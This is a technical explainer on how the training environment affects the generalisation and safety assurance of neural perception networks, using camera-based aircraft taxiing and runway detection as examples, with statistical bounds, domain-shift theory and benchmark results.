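# How the choice of training environment affects the generalisation and safety assurance of perception networks

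## Perception networks, training environments and what safety assurance asks of them

A perception network is a neural network that turns images from a vehicle's sensors into estimates that the vehicle acts on, such as the position of a runway or the distance to a lane marking. Engineers train it on a large collection of images, each paired with the correct answer. Its accuracy depends on where and in what conditions they collected those images. Authorities that approve aircraft and cars need evidence of how the network performs in actual use, where conditions never exactly match those in the collection, and much of the difficulty in approving these networks comes from that mismatch.

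### An aircraft that steers by camera

Researchers have studied in unusual detail a small system that taxis an aircraft along a runway without a pilot's input. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a typical version. A camera on the wing of an unmanned aircraft points towards the nose. From each colour image, 360 by 200 pixels, a convolutional neural network estimates cross-track error (CTE) and heading error. CTE is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. Heading error is the angle between the direction in which the aircraft points and the direction of the runway. A conventional controller, with no learned components, converts the two estimates into steering commands. The camera takes its next image after the aircraft has moved, so each estimate affects the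 images that follow. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

In that version, the aircraft should stay within 2 m of the centreline, a limit based on what professional pilots told the developers. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype with the same basic design, for which Boeing set a limit of 1.5 m. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses the same task and two outputs.

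The controller can be very simple. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s steers by one line of arithmetic:

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

Here p is the estimated CTE in metres, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle, both in degrees. An aircraft 2 m to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of −1.48°, back towards the left. If every CTE estimate is 2 m too low, the aircraft settles where the estimate is zero, 2 m to the right of the centreline, even though the controller works as designed. A constant error in the CTE estimate therefore displaces the aircraft by the same distance. Errors that change sign from one image to the next do less harm, because the steering corrections largely cancel.

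An average error is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports a TaxiNet network's mean absolute error as 1.185 m for CTE and 7.86° for heading. If the limit is 1.5 m, an average error of 1.185 m could be tolerable or dangerous, depending on whether the errors scatter or all fall on the same side in certain conditions, such as afternoon light.

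### What the network learns from labelled images

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a bright stripe on a dark background. The network repeats this across the image, so the same filter can detect its pattern anywhere in it.

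*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses a small taxiing network that takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Each of its eight filters covers 8 by 8 pixels and fits on the image exactly twice, which gives 16 sums. Two further layers of eight units each combine those sums, and a last step turns the final eight values into a CTE and a heading angle. Each of the 32 units replaces negative results with zero, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relations. The network that Asaadi and colleagues studied is also built from convolutions, but it has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights.

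Nobody sets the weights by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, describes the usual method, supervised learning: a cost function measures the difference between the network's output and the correct answer, or label, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. For taxiing, the label is the true CTE and heading error at the moment of the image, which a flight simulator can supply from its internal variables. A common cost for one output is the mean squared error,

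(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of n images, yᵢ its true CTE, w the weights and f the network. Paint and centrelines appear nowhere in this formula. Any regularity in the n images that helps to predict yᵢ lowers the cost, whether it is the painted line, the edge of the grass or the way the noon light falls on the tarmac. Some of those regularities hold at every airport and some hold only on the day of the recording, and the cost function does not distinguish them.

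Engineers usually divide their labelled images into training, validation and test sets. They fit the network's weights on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which candidate network to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate the error on new images. If the test error is much higher than the training error, the network has overfitted, meaning that its weights have been fitted to chance details of the training images.

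According to the University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance for developers of autonomous systems, performance on test data should not fall far below performance on training data, and the training data should cover all the operating scenarios in the defined environment. An ordinary random split into training and test sets checks for overfitting but not for coverage. If engineers shuffle the images from a few clear noon runs and set a fifth of them aside for testing, the test images also come only from clear noon runs, so a low test error is no evidence about performance in fog. The test error may be too low even as an estimate for clear noon, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and shuffling puts near-copies into both sets.

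### Training environments and degrees of novelty

The training environment consists of the places, weather, light, camera and image source used to produce the training images. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai used one airport in a flight simulator with five kinds of weather and four times of day. The network's training images came from only one of the 20 possible environments, clear weather at noon. Fremont and colleagues varied the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its orientation, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.

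Neither list includes the camera or the image source, because both stayed fixed, but they shape the images just as much. The camera's mounting determines where the centreline appears in the frame. *VeriX* (2022), which presents a method for explaining network outputs, also crops and shrinks the wing camera's picture before the network receives it. Fremont and colleagues noticed a quirk in their flight simulator, X-Plane, which seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%. A developer who recorded images at 10% could have believed that the training set covered light rain when every picture showed dry weather.

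The word "unseen" covers different situations. Suppose a network is trained on images from clear mornings and overcast afternoons at one runway. Another clear morning there provides new images from a known environment. The aircraft may be 1.3 m left of the centreline, in a position that appears in no training image, but the light and markings look the same. Ordinary test sets measure performance in this case.

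The training set includes clear skies and afternoons, but no clear afternoons. On the runway that Fremont and colleagues simulated, the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon, and cloud makes it much fainter. A sharp shadow therefore appears only on clear afternoons, so no image in this training set would contain one.

Fog is a completely new condition for the same network, and so is an intersection where a crossing runway hides the centreline and edge markings. The training images contain little information about the right output in these conditions, but the network still produces a number in its usual format. EASA uses "out of sample" for any data absent from development, and "out of distribution" for data from a different distribution than the training set's. Fog is plainly out of distribution. The clear afternoon probably is too, though a developer who checks weather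 and time of day separately would miss it.

Whether an image counts as inside the stated conditions also depends on which conditions the engineers thought to list. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "novelty" for data that count as inside those conditions only because the list lacks a parameter. For example, a list might include time of day and cloud but not date. It would then not distinguish three o'clock in December from three o'clock in June, although at a European airport the December sun is lower and the shadows are longer.

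### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

Conventional aircraft software is approved through a process called development assurance. Engineers write down requirements, derive a design from them, and show that the code implements the requirements and that tests cover them. This process suits the steering controller well, because its factor of −0.74 follows from the requirement that the aircraft return to the centreline, and an engineer can work out what would happen if the factor were −0.4.

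Conventional software assurance suits the perception network badly. The network's code consists of routines that multiply and add. These can pass every review while the aircraft still runs off the side, because the network's behaviour depends on two million weights learned from the training images. No particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "disregard the aircraft's shadow". Nor could developers write the requirements in checkable detail, since one image holds 216,000 colour values and they use learning because nobody can write down which patterns of values mean "1.3 m left".

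Kaakai and colleagues trace the change to how systems are designed. Engineers used to specify and program the intended behaviour, whereas statistical algorithms now infer it from data. EASA (2026) concludes in a conference paper that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

More testing helps, but it is harder to generalise from a few test inputs for a network than for ordinary code. A tester of ordinary code can often argue that a few values from a range are enough, because one branch of the code handles the whole range. A network has no such branch, so good results at noon and at four o'clock don't guarantee a good result at two.

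EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs and generalises well enough for its use. This moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. The guidance is still developing, and EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment in June 2026.

### Stating the conditions and making the argument

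No one can judge whether a dataset is representative until someone states what it should represent. The operational design domain (ODD) states this by defining the conditions in which a system, or its learned component, is designed to work. The idea comes from the car industry. EASA expects an ODD for a learned component to give the operating parameters, their ranges and distributions, and the dependencies between the parameters.

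Fremont and colleagues' test conditions would serve as a rough outline for taxiing. They cover 6 am to 6 pm local time, positions up to 8 m either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway, and headings up to 30° off the runway's direction. Rain occurs only with cloud types that can produce it, which is the kind of dependency EASA has in mind.

A component's ODD can be narrower than the vehicle's. In an example about take-off, Kaakai and colleagues exclude altitudes below sea level from the learned model's domain because too few data exist there. Another part of the aircraft, or a pilot, must then handle those altitudes. The ODD is also distinct from the training environment, because it lists the conditions in which the designers intend the component to work, and the training images may not cover them all. An ODD can include overcast weather, for example, even if the training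 set has no overcast images.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For taxiing, the developers might argue that the aircraft will not leave the side of the runway because it stays within 2 m of the centreline. They would then argue that it stays there because the controller corrects any drift and the CTE estimates are accurate enough throughout the ODD. As evidence that the estimates are accurate enough, they would cite tests of the network in specified environments.

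Asaadi and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that regulators have already accepted safety cases, the older and narrower form, for new kinds of drone operation that no rules covered. The form shows where the evidence falls short of a claim. For example, results gathered at noon in clear weather support a claim about the whole operational design domain (ODD) only for those conditions. However, the same researchers warn in their 2020 paper that engineers usually write the argument before the system enters service, and later changes can invalidate its assumptions about the environment.

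### Sensitivity and specificity

Evidence about the 2 m limit often comes from checking, for each image, whether the aircraft was truly within the limit and whether the network's estimate put it there. In this literature, "positive" means within the allowed offset, which is the safe state, unlike in medicine, where a positive result usually means that something is wrong. The counts below, for 1,000 images, are invented.

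| | Estimate within 2 m | Estimate beyond 2 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft truly within 2 m | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Aircraft truly beyond 2 m | 99 | 1 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly safe positions that the network classifies as safe, here 891 out of 900, or 0.99. Specificity is the share of true excursions that it classifies as excursions, here 1 out of 100, or 0.01. The network classifies 892 of the 1,000 images correctly but misses 99 of the 100 excursions. Low specificity is dangerous because the aircraft can stray without the controller detecting it. Low sensitivity is less dangerous, since it mainly causes false alarms and needless stops.

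These invented figures are close to a real result. Asaadi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.01 for a system whose network was trained only in clear weather and then tested at midday under overcast skies. A network that output "on the centreline" for every image would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Both measures ignore the size of a mistake, so an aircraft at 2.1 m with an estimate of 1.9 m counts the same as one at 7 m with an estimate of zero. A test set in which the aircraft never strays also gives no value for specificity, which is a problem because careful test drives tend to stay near the line.

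### From training images to approval

A case for approving such an aircraft has to connect the training images to the network's errors in each environment of the ODD, those errors to the aircraft's movement, and the resulting risk to what a regulator will accept. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Asaadi and colleagues note that an aircraft can break its 2 m limit even with an accurate network, since the limit applies to the whole system. An estimate of the aircraft's risk based on error rates measured at noon in clear weather is valid only for taxiing in those conditions. The first question is therefore why a network's errors change so much when its surroundings do.

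## Why accuracy in one environment does not carry over to another

What an ordinary test set can prove has mathematical limits, which apply to every network, however carefully its developers trained it.

### What a test result proves

Suppose engineers finish training a taxiing network and then run it on n images from outside the training set. They count an error whenever the CTE estimate is off by more than 0.5 m. By chance, the share of errors in the test, ê, will differ a little from the true error rate e, which is the share they would find if they could go on testing forever. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference:

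Pr(|ê − e| ≥ m) ≤ 2 exp(−2nm²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives m = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 independent images, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that errs on 2% of those images therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the result holds for networks of any size. The margin shrinks slowly as images are added, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million images.

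The engineers must also fix the network before the test. If they test 100 candidates and keep the best, its score is partly due to luck. Allowing for all 100 replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000, which widens the margin only modestly, to 2.0 points. But engineers who test, adjust the network and test again on the same images seldom keep count of the candidates.

A margin of 1.4 points is useless for failures that should almost never happen. Engineers can do better if the test contains no failures at all. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance drops below 5%, they can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, which requires

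n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3/p

Under the statistical rule of three, engineers need about 300,000 independent images without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, applied the same formula to cars in Germany, where human drivers cover at least 250 million km per death. Their most favourable case assumes one labelled frame per 10 m driven, a target of ten times human safety, and a perception system that accounts for half of the acceptable risk. Even this case requires 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost more than a trillion euros. They describe several of these factors as rough guesses, but even a tenth of the total would be 150 billion frames.

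### Consecutive frames are not independent images

The sample size in both calculations is the number of independent images, and a video contains far fewer of those than frames. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera running at 30 frames per second moves 17 cm between frames. If the network misreads the centreline in one frame, it will very probably misread it in the next. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than 1 m apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 m. On that assumption, 10,000 consecutive frames, or about five and a half minutes of taxiing, amount to only 167 independent images, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 10.5 percentage points.

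Whether errors are independent depends on how long their cause lasts, as well as on distance. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, compares two reasons why a network might misplace an oncoming car. Errors due to rain can count as independent from frame to frame, given that it is raining. If the car's reflective paint causes the error, the error recurs in every frame. Low sun on wet tarmac would similarly affect a taxiing network for a whole run.

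Some researchers count scenes instead of frames as independent observations. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 validation frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but these come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, so the paper computes confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes. For errors that depend on the weather, a taxiing test with 100,000 frames from 12 mornings has closer to 12 independent observations than to 100,000.

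Correlated errors also weaken a popular way around these large numbers, which is to install several networks and rely on them not failing together. If two networks each fail independently on 1% of images, both fail on 1 image in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, architectures and starting weights, and found that the correlation between their errors stayed near 0.60 even for the most diverse networks. At that correlation, two networks that each fail on 1% of images would both fail on about 0.6% of images, 60 times as often as if their failures were independent.

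Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a project led by Airbus, they developed statistical tests that put an upper confidence limit on a trained network's remaining error probability. For obstacle detection on slow freight trains, they calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with three redundant modules of two channels each, and they hope to transfer the method to aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing. However, they treat the redundant channels as statistically independent. The experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues used only small academic datasets, but they are reason enough to measure that independence before relying on it.

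### The hidden assumption of one distribution

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three bound the failure rate only for the distribution that produced the test images. If a network has no failures on 300,000 images taken at noon in clear weather, that result puts no limit on its failure rate in fog. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across two domains, so the usual theoretical error bound fails too.

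A very simple change to the input images can make a network fail. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) tested a steering network, trained in a driving simulator, on images brightened by adding a constant to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 255). The network still steered acceptably with 40 added, reached its limit at 80, and no longer followed the road at 120. Darkening had about the same effect. This was a toy experiment on recorded frames, so the steering never changed the next image, but the road and the correct steering angles were the same throughout.

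### A bound that covers two environments

If the standard bound fails, one can ask whether another bound survives a change of environment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. They call the training environment the source and the new environment the target, and they consider yes/no questions, such as whether the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. For any network h from a given class of networks,

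e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here e_T(h) is the target error and e_S(h) the source error, which an ordinary test set can estimate.

The divergence d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two networks can change from the source environment to the target environment. Any two networks in the class give different answers on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of networks in the class.

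The joint error λ is the sum of the source error and the target error of h*, the network that does best on both environments together. If λ is large, no network in the class does well in both environments. A difference in camera mounting could make λ large. If the camera sits 0.5 m further out on one aircraft than on another, the same picture corresponds to a different nose-wheel position on each aircraft. For some pictures near the 2 m limit, every network must then be wrong on one aircraft or the other.

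The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target images. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source images by at most ½ d. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

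Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a divergence of this kind without labels from the target. Engineers mark each image as source or target and train a classifier to tell them apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. For taxiing, the divergence between clear weather and fog is large, because almost any network can tell the two apart. A flexible class will contain two networks that agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one. Half of d is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate above 100%. A particular network may still be accurate in fog, but the bound does not reflect this, because d depends on the worst pair in the class and not on the network that the engineers trained.

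In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) tabulated 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none had been computed in full in the paper that introduced it. Most contain a term like λ, which cannot be estimated without labelled target images. Many also require a maximum over all networks in the class. This maximum is intractable to compute, and approximating it gives a lower limit, whereas a guarantee needs an upper one.

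The two researchers then computed four bounds on images of digits and on chest X-rays. All four exceeded 100% at first. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting distribution over the network's weights and measured how far further training moved away from it. This is an advance, but the conditions were favourable. Every kind of image in the target also occurred in the source, at worst about 11 times less often, and the researchers assumed they knew the exact ratios. The guarantee also applied to networks drawn at random from a distribution, not to one specific network. Such a guarantee might suit an airport with more overcast days than the training set, but it would not cover fog if the training set contained none.

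*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes pairs of target problems that look identical from the source data but require different answers. A method that learns from source data alone therefore cannot guarantee low error on both, and no proof can fully remove this difficulty. One recent alternative gives the learner unlabelled target images and lets it reject the target instead of producing a network.

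Labelled target images help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mix, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The penalty for the change of environment becomes (1 − α)(½ d + λ), which falls to zero as α approaches 1. But a larger α also makes training depend more on the target images, and if there are few of them, chance variation in the sample has a larger effect on the result.

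### How a small gap in coverage dominates the total

The overall error rate is the average of the error rates in the different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose that the training and test images cover 95% of an aircraft's operation, and that the network errs on 1% of images there and on 40% in the other 5%:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295

The overall error is 2.95%, and two thirds of it comes from the uncovered 5%. A test set from the covered conditions would show an error of 1%, and adding more images from those conditions would only make that estimate more precise. Halving the error in the covered conditions lowers the total to about 2.5%, while halving it in the uncovered conditions lowers it to 1.95%.

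In practice the engineers don't know the 40% failure rate. Without any evidence about the uncovered conditions, the only safe assumption is that the network fails on every image there, which puts the overall failure rate at 5.95%. On the same assumption, that rate can be below 1 in 100,000 only if uncovered conditions make up less than 1 in 100,000 of the operation, however good the network is elsewhere.

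The problem is worse because the uncovered 5% would be concentrated at particular times of the year. It might consist of the foggy mornings, so the errors would occur together. If they also share a direction, the steering corrections will not cancel them.

### Shortcut features

An error rate can jump from 1% to 40% because a network has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. In an invented example, a runway is 45 m wide, so the grass begins 22.5 m from the centreline. A network can estimate CTE from the painted line, or it can take the distance to the left-hand edge and subtract 22.5 m. If each method alone has a typical error of 0.3 m and the two errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the error to 0.21 m. Training minimises error, so it will favour a network that uses both methods.

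The aircraft then moves to a runway 30 m wide, where the edge is 15 m from the centreline. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the paint gives an estimate of zero and the edge gives −7.5 m. The network outputs the average, −3.75 m, and this constant error displaces the aircraft 3.75 m to the right of the centreline, outside the 2 m limit. In an ordinary test on the 45 m runway, the shortcut would have looked like an improvement.

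Suppose that the engineers train on equal numbers of images from runways 30, 45 and 60 m wide. The edge method is then wrong by 7.5 m, in one direction or the other, on two thirds of the images. If the network still combines the two estimates as a weighted average, minimising the mean squared error gives the edge method a weight of about 0.2%, and the displacement on the 30 m runway falls to 2 cm. The new runways reduce the weight because the edge method fails on them during training, whereas adding ten more 45 m runways would have left the weight at one half.

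Training data therefore has to vary in the property that the shortcut depends on, and engineers may not know which property that is. For example, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) notes that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. People, by contrast, easily recognise an object in a line drawing. Training only on photographs does little to make a classifier learn shapes. Similarly, if every taxiing image comes from one flight simulator, a peculiarity in how it draws tarmac could be a reliable cue at every simulated airport but absent from a real one.

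### Training methods for unseen environments

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools images from all environments and minimises the average error, so the network can keep a shortcut that rarely fails. If 1% of the images in the example showed 30 m runways and the rest showed 45 m runways, the network would still give the edge a weight of about 12%, and the aircraft would settle 0.9 m off the line on a 30 m runway.

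Research on domain generalisation looks for methods that do better in environments from which the developers have no images at all. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the training environments separately. It splits the network into a part Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a final step w, which turns the features into an estimate. Training then solves

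minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The condition would exclude the runway edge. With the edge as a feature, the best final step subtracts 22.5 m on one runway and 15 m on another, so no single w is best on both. With the painted line as the feature, the same w works everywhere.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) surveys other methods with similar aims. Some make the features statistically similar across environments. Others simulate the shift during training by holding out one training environment at a time, and still others generate altered images to widen the training set. Making features similar is risky because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the identity of the environment may carry information that the network needs for the right answer.

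Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then compared these methods on equal terms using a common test suite, DomainBed. Researchers using it train a model on several environments and test it on another, which they do not look at when choosing settings. In their comparison, carefully tuned plain training matched or beat the specialised methods on average. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites two later results consistent with this. The first, from a 2021 theoretical analysis, is that invariant risk minimisation and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on plain training. The second is that ERM++, a better-tuned version of plain training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed in 2025.

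*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows the DomainBed protocol, using five image collections. Of the five, TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from cameras at fixed locations, is the closest to the situation of an aircraft at a new airport. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists the accuracy of plain training at each held-out location, which ranges from 35.7% to 56.9% and averages 46.1%. CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across environments, has a published average of 47.6%. When the researchers repeated both experiments, plain training reached 49.0% and CORAL only 41.6%. CORAL's published lead of 1.5 points therefore means little, since the rerun turned it into a deficit of 7.4 points. The accuracy of plain training varied by 21.2 points between camera locations,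 far more than the published difference between the two methods.

These benchmarks test object recognition, not CTE estimation, so their accuracies do not transfer to taxiing. The results still show that a developer cannot count on a special training method to make up for missing environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* suggests giving the predictor information about the environment when the same image calls for different answers in different places. For taxiing, the extra input could be the camera's position or the runway's width.

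### Large pretrained networks

Benchmark scores have nevertheless risen sharply, mainly because researchers now start from networks pretrained on very large image collections. The most common choice is CLIP, which learned from at least 400 million images and captions to place each image close to its caption in a shared space. Researchers then fine-tune it on their own, much smaller dataset.

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks trained on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether it had generalised from photographs or had been trained on many sketches. They sorted about 200 million images from the web and found that at least 7.9%, about 16 million, were sketches, paintings or similar depictions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images only. This version performed markedly worse on sketches and paintings, so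 a large part of the original skill came from similar images in the training set.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) looked at what fine-tuning adds. They first measured how closely CLIP placed each test image to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost perfect on images with a close match but could be close to zero on those with a poor match. They then split the five DomainBed collections by how well the images matched. On the well-matched images, recent methods sometimes beat a network trained on the target environment itself. Every method tested did poorly on the rest, and the newest were no better there than older ones.

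Pretraining may help a taxiing system in rain or at dusk if the network learned to interpret such scenes from its original images. It also makes the training environment much harder to describe. A developer who collects taxiing images at three airports can list their weather, light and camera positions, but cannot easily do so for 400 million pictures from the web. Those pictures may include hundreds of a fourth airport where the developer collected no images. A good result at that airport would then be weaker evidence that the system will work at a fifth.

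## Runway detection at unseen airports, at night and across image sources

A landing system has to find the runway, often at an airport that appears in none of its training images. Published experiments on this task vary the airport, the lighting and the image source, and some test on real photographs.

### From a picture to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides vision-based landing into three stages, following a design by Daedalean. First, a detector draws a bounding box (a rectangle) around the runway. A second network then searches the image, cropped to that box, for the runway's four corners and edge lines. The last stage calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from those points, which can be done with ordinary geometry and no learned component. If the box leaves out a corner of the runway, the second network cannot find that corner.

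Distance makes the first stage hard. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60° field of view, so a runway 45 m wide measures about 7 pixels across from 6,000 m away and about 142 pixels from 280 m. A box placed 2 pixels too far left is off by 13.5 m at 6,000 m and by 0.6 m at 280 m.

Engineers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. At a distance of 6,000 m, if both boxes are 7 pixels wide and the predicted one is 2 pixels too far to one side, they share 5 pixels of width and cover 9 in total, so the IoU is 0.56. At 280 m, the same 2-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.97.

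Average precision (AP) combines these judgements over a whole test set. The detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and the engineers go through the boxes from the most to the least confident. A box is correct if its IoU with a runway reaches a chosen threshold. After k boxes, the precision Pₖ is the share of those boxes that are correct, and the recall Rₖ is the share of all runways found so far. Then

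AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Suppose a test set contains four runways and the detector draws five boxes, which are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each correct box raises recall by a quarter and the missed runway adds nothing, so AP is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ¾ = 0.69.

Researchers often compute AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and average the results. One detector in LARD 2.0 finds nearly every runway but often places the box loosely, so it scores 0.97 at the lenient threshold of 0.50 but only 0.70 averaged over all ten. An average AP of 0.70, or 70 on a scale to 100, therefore does not mean that the detector missed 30% of the runways.

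### Real and simulated training images, by day and by night

Photographing real approaches is expensive, and in bad conditions it is dangerous. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a project of Airbus and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, uses a private collection of photographs from 27 airports in the United States. The team trained on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 of these airports and tested on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from the other eight. They also used the flight simulator X-Plane 12 to make 10,000 images of 199 airports around the world, including the 19 training airports but none of the eight test airports.

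The simulator supplies exact labels. The team calculated the labels for the real photographs from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runways, so a miscalibrated sensor can put a label in the wrong place, and a runway hidden by cloud can still be labelled. These labelling errors in the test photographs lower the detector's score even when the detector is right.

Every run used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies and refines them. The detector started from weights pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each run trained for 10,000 steps with eight images per step, or 80,000 images counting any repeats, and the team compared five ways of choosing those images.

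One run used only real images and another used only simulated ones. A third drew at random from the pooled 11,000 images, of which one in eleven was real, so each image appeared about seven times. A fourth used four real and four simulated images in every step, so each real image appeared about 40 times and each simulated one only four times.

The fifth kept this equal sampling and added an alignment loss, which the team adapted from an earlier method called CARE:

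total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

The detection loss penalises wrong boxes. The alignment loss grows with the distance between the network's features for real runways and its features for simulated ones, so training pushes the network to represent the two alike. This is a form of domain adaptation, which uses data from the target environment to narrow the gap between the source and target environments. The alignment loss is meant to reduce the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

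The team ran the comparison twice. In the first round, all the simulated images showed daytime. In the second, half of the 10,000 images showed night, at the same 199 airports.

| Training images | Day AP (simulated images all by day) | Day AP (half of simulated images at night) | Night AP (half of simulated images at night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated only | 59.04 | 57.55 | 43.22 |
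| Random mix | 65.25 | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Equal sampling | 64.01 | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| Equal sampling and alignment loss | 63.66 | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The real-only detector, trained without simulated images in either round, loses 43 points at night. A runway keeps its shape after dark, but its texture and colour change completely and rows of lights mark its outline. In a night photograph that Chigot and colleagues present as typical, this detector draws no box, while the other four find the runway.

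Adding real photographs to the simulated training images improved detection much more by day than by night. In the second round, the network trained on the random mix scored 9.2 points higher on day photographs than the one trained on simulated images alone, but only 0.2 points higher on night photographs. The benefit of training on 1,000 real daytime photographs does not seem to have carried over to real photographs taken at night.

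The evidence for the alignment loss is weak. It gave the best results in the second round, where it beat the random mix by 0.73 points by day and 0.37 by night, but in the first round it was 1.59 points behind. The team reports one score per method, from 25 photographs at each of eight airports, so differences of this size could be chance. They describe the benefit over simple mixing as modest.

The published tables do not show how much of the rise from 15 to 43 points came from the simulated night images, because they give no night score for the detectors trained on simulated daytime images. Chigot and colleagues conclude that simulated night images greatly improve detection at night, but every detector that did well at night had also trained on at least nine thousand more images than the real-only detector, from 180 more airports, and this variety could have helped too. Running the first-round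 detectors on the same 200 night photographs would settle the question, since the closer the first-round random mix scored to 43, the less the night images would have contributed.

The best night score is still almost 24 points below the best day score, and the experiment also does not show why. No detector was trained on real night photographs, so the gap could come from unrealistic simulated night images or from the difficulty of seeing a runway in the dark.

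Eight airports make a small sample. Even if engineers had drawn them at random and found no trouble at any of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector has trouble at no more than 31% of airports, using the calculation behind the rule of three. All eight are also in the United States, like the 19 airports in the real training set.

### A dataset built around the approach

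*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) is an open dataset for runway detection, made mostly of Google Earth images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings. It covers only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. LARD 2.0 extends it to 260 of the world's busiest airports, with about 980 runways.

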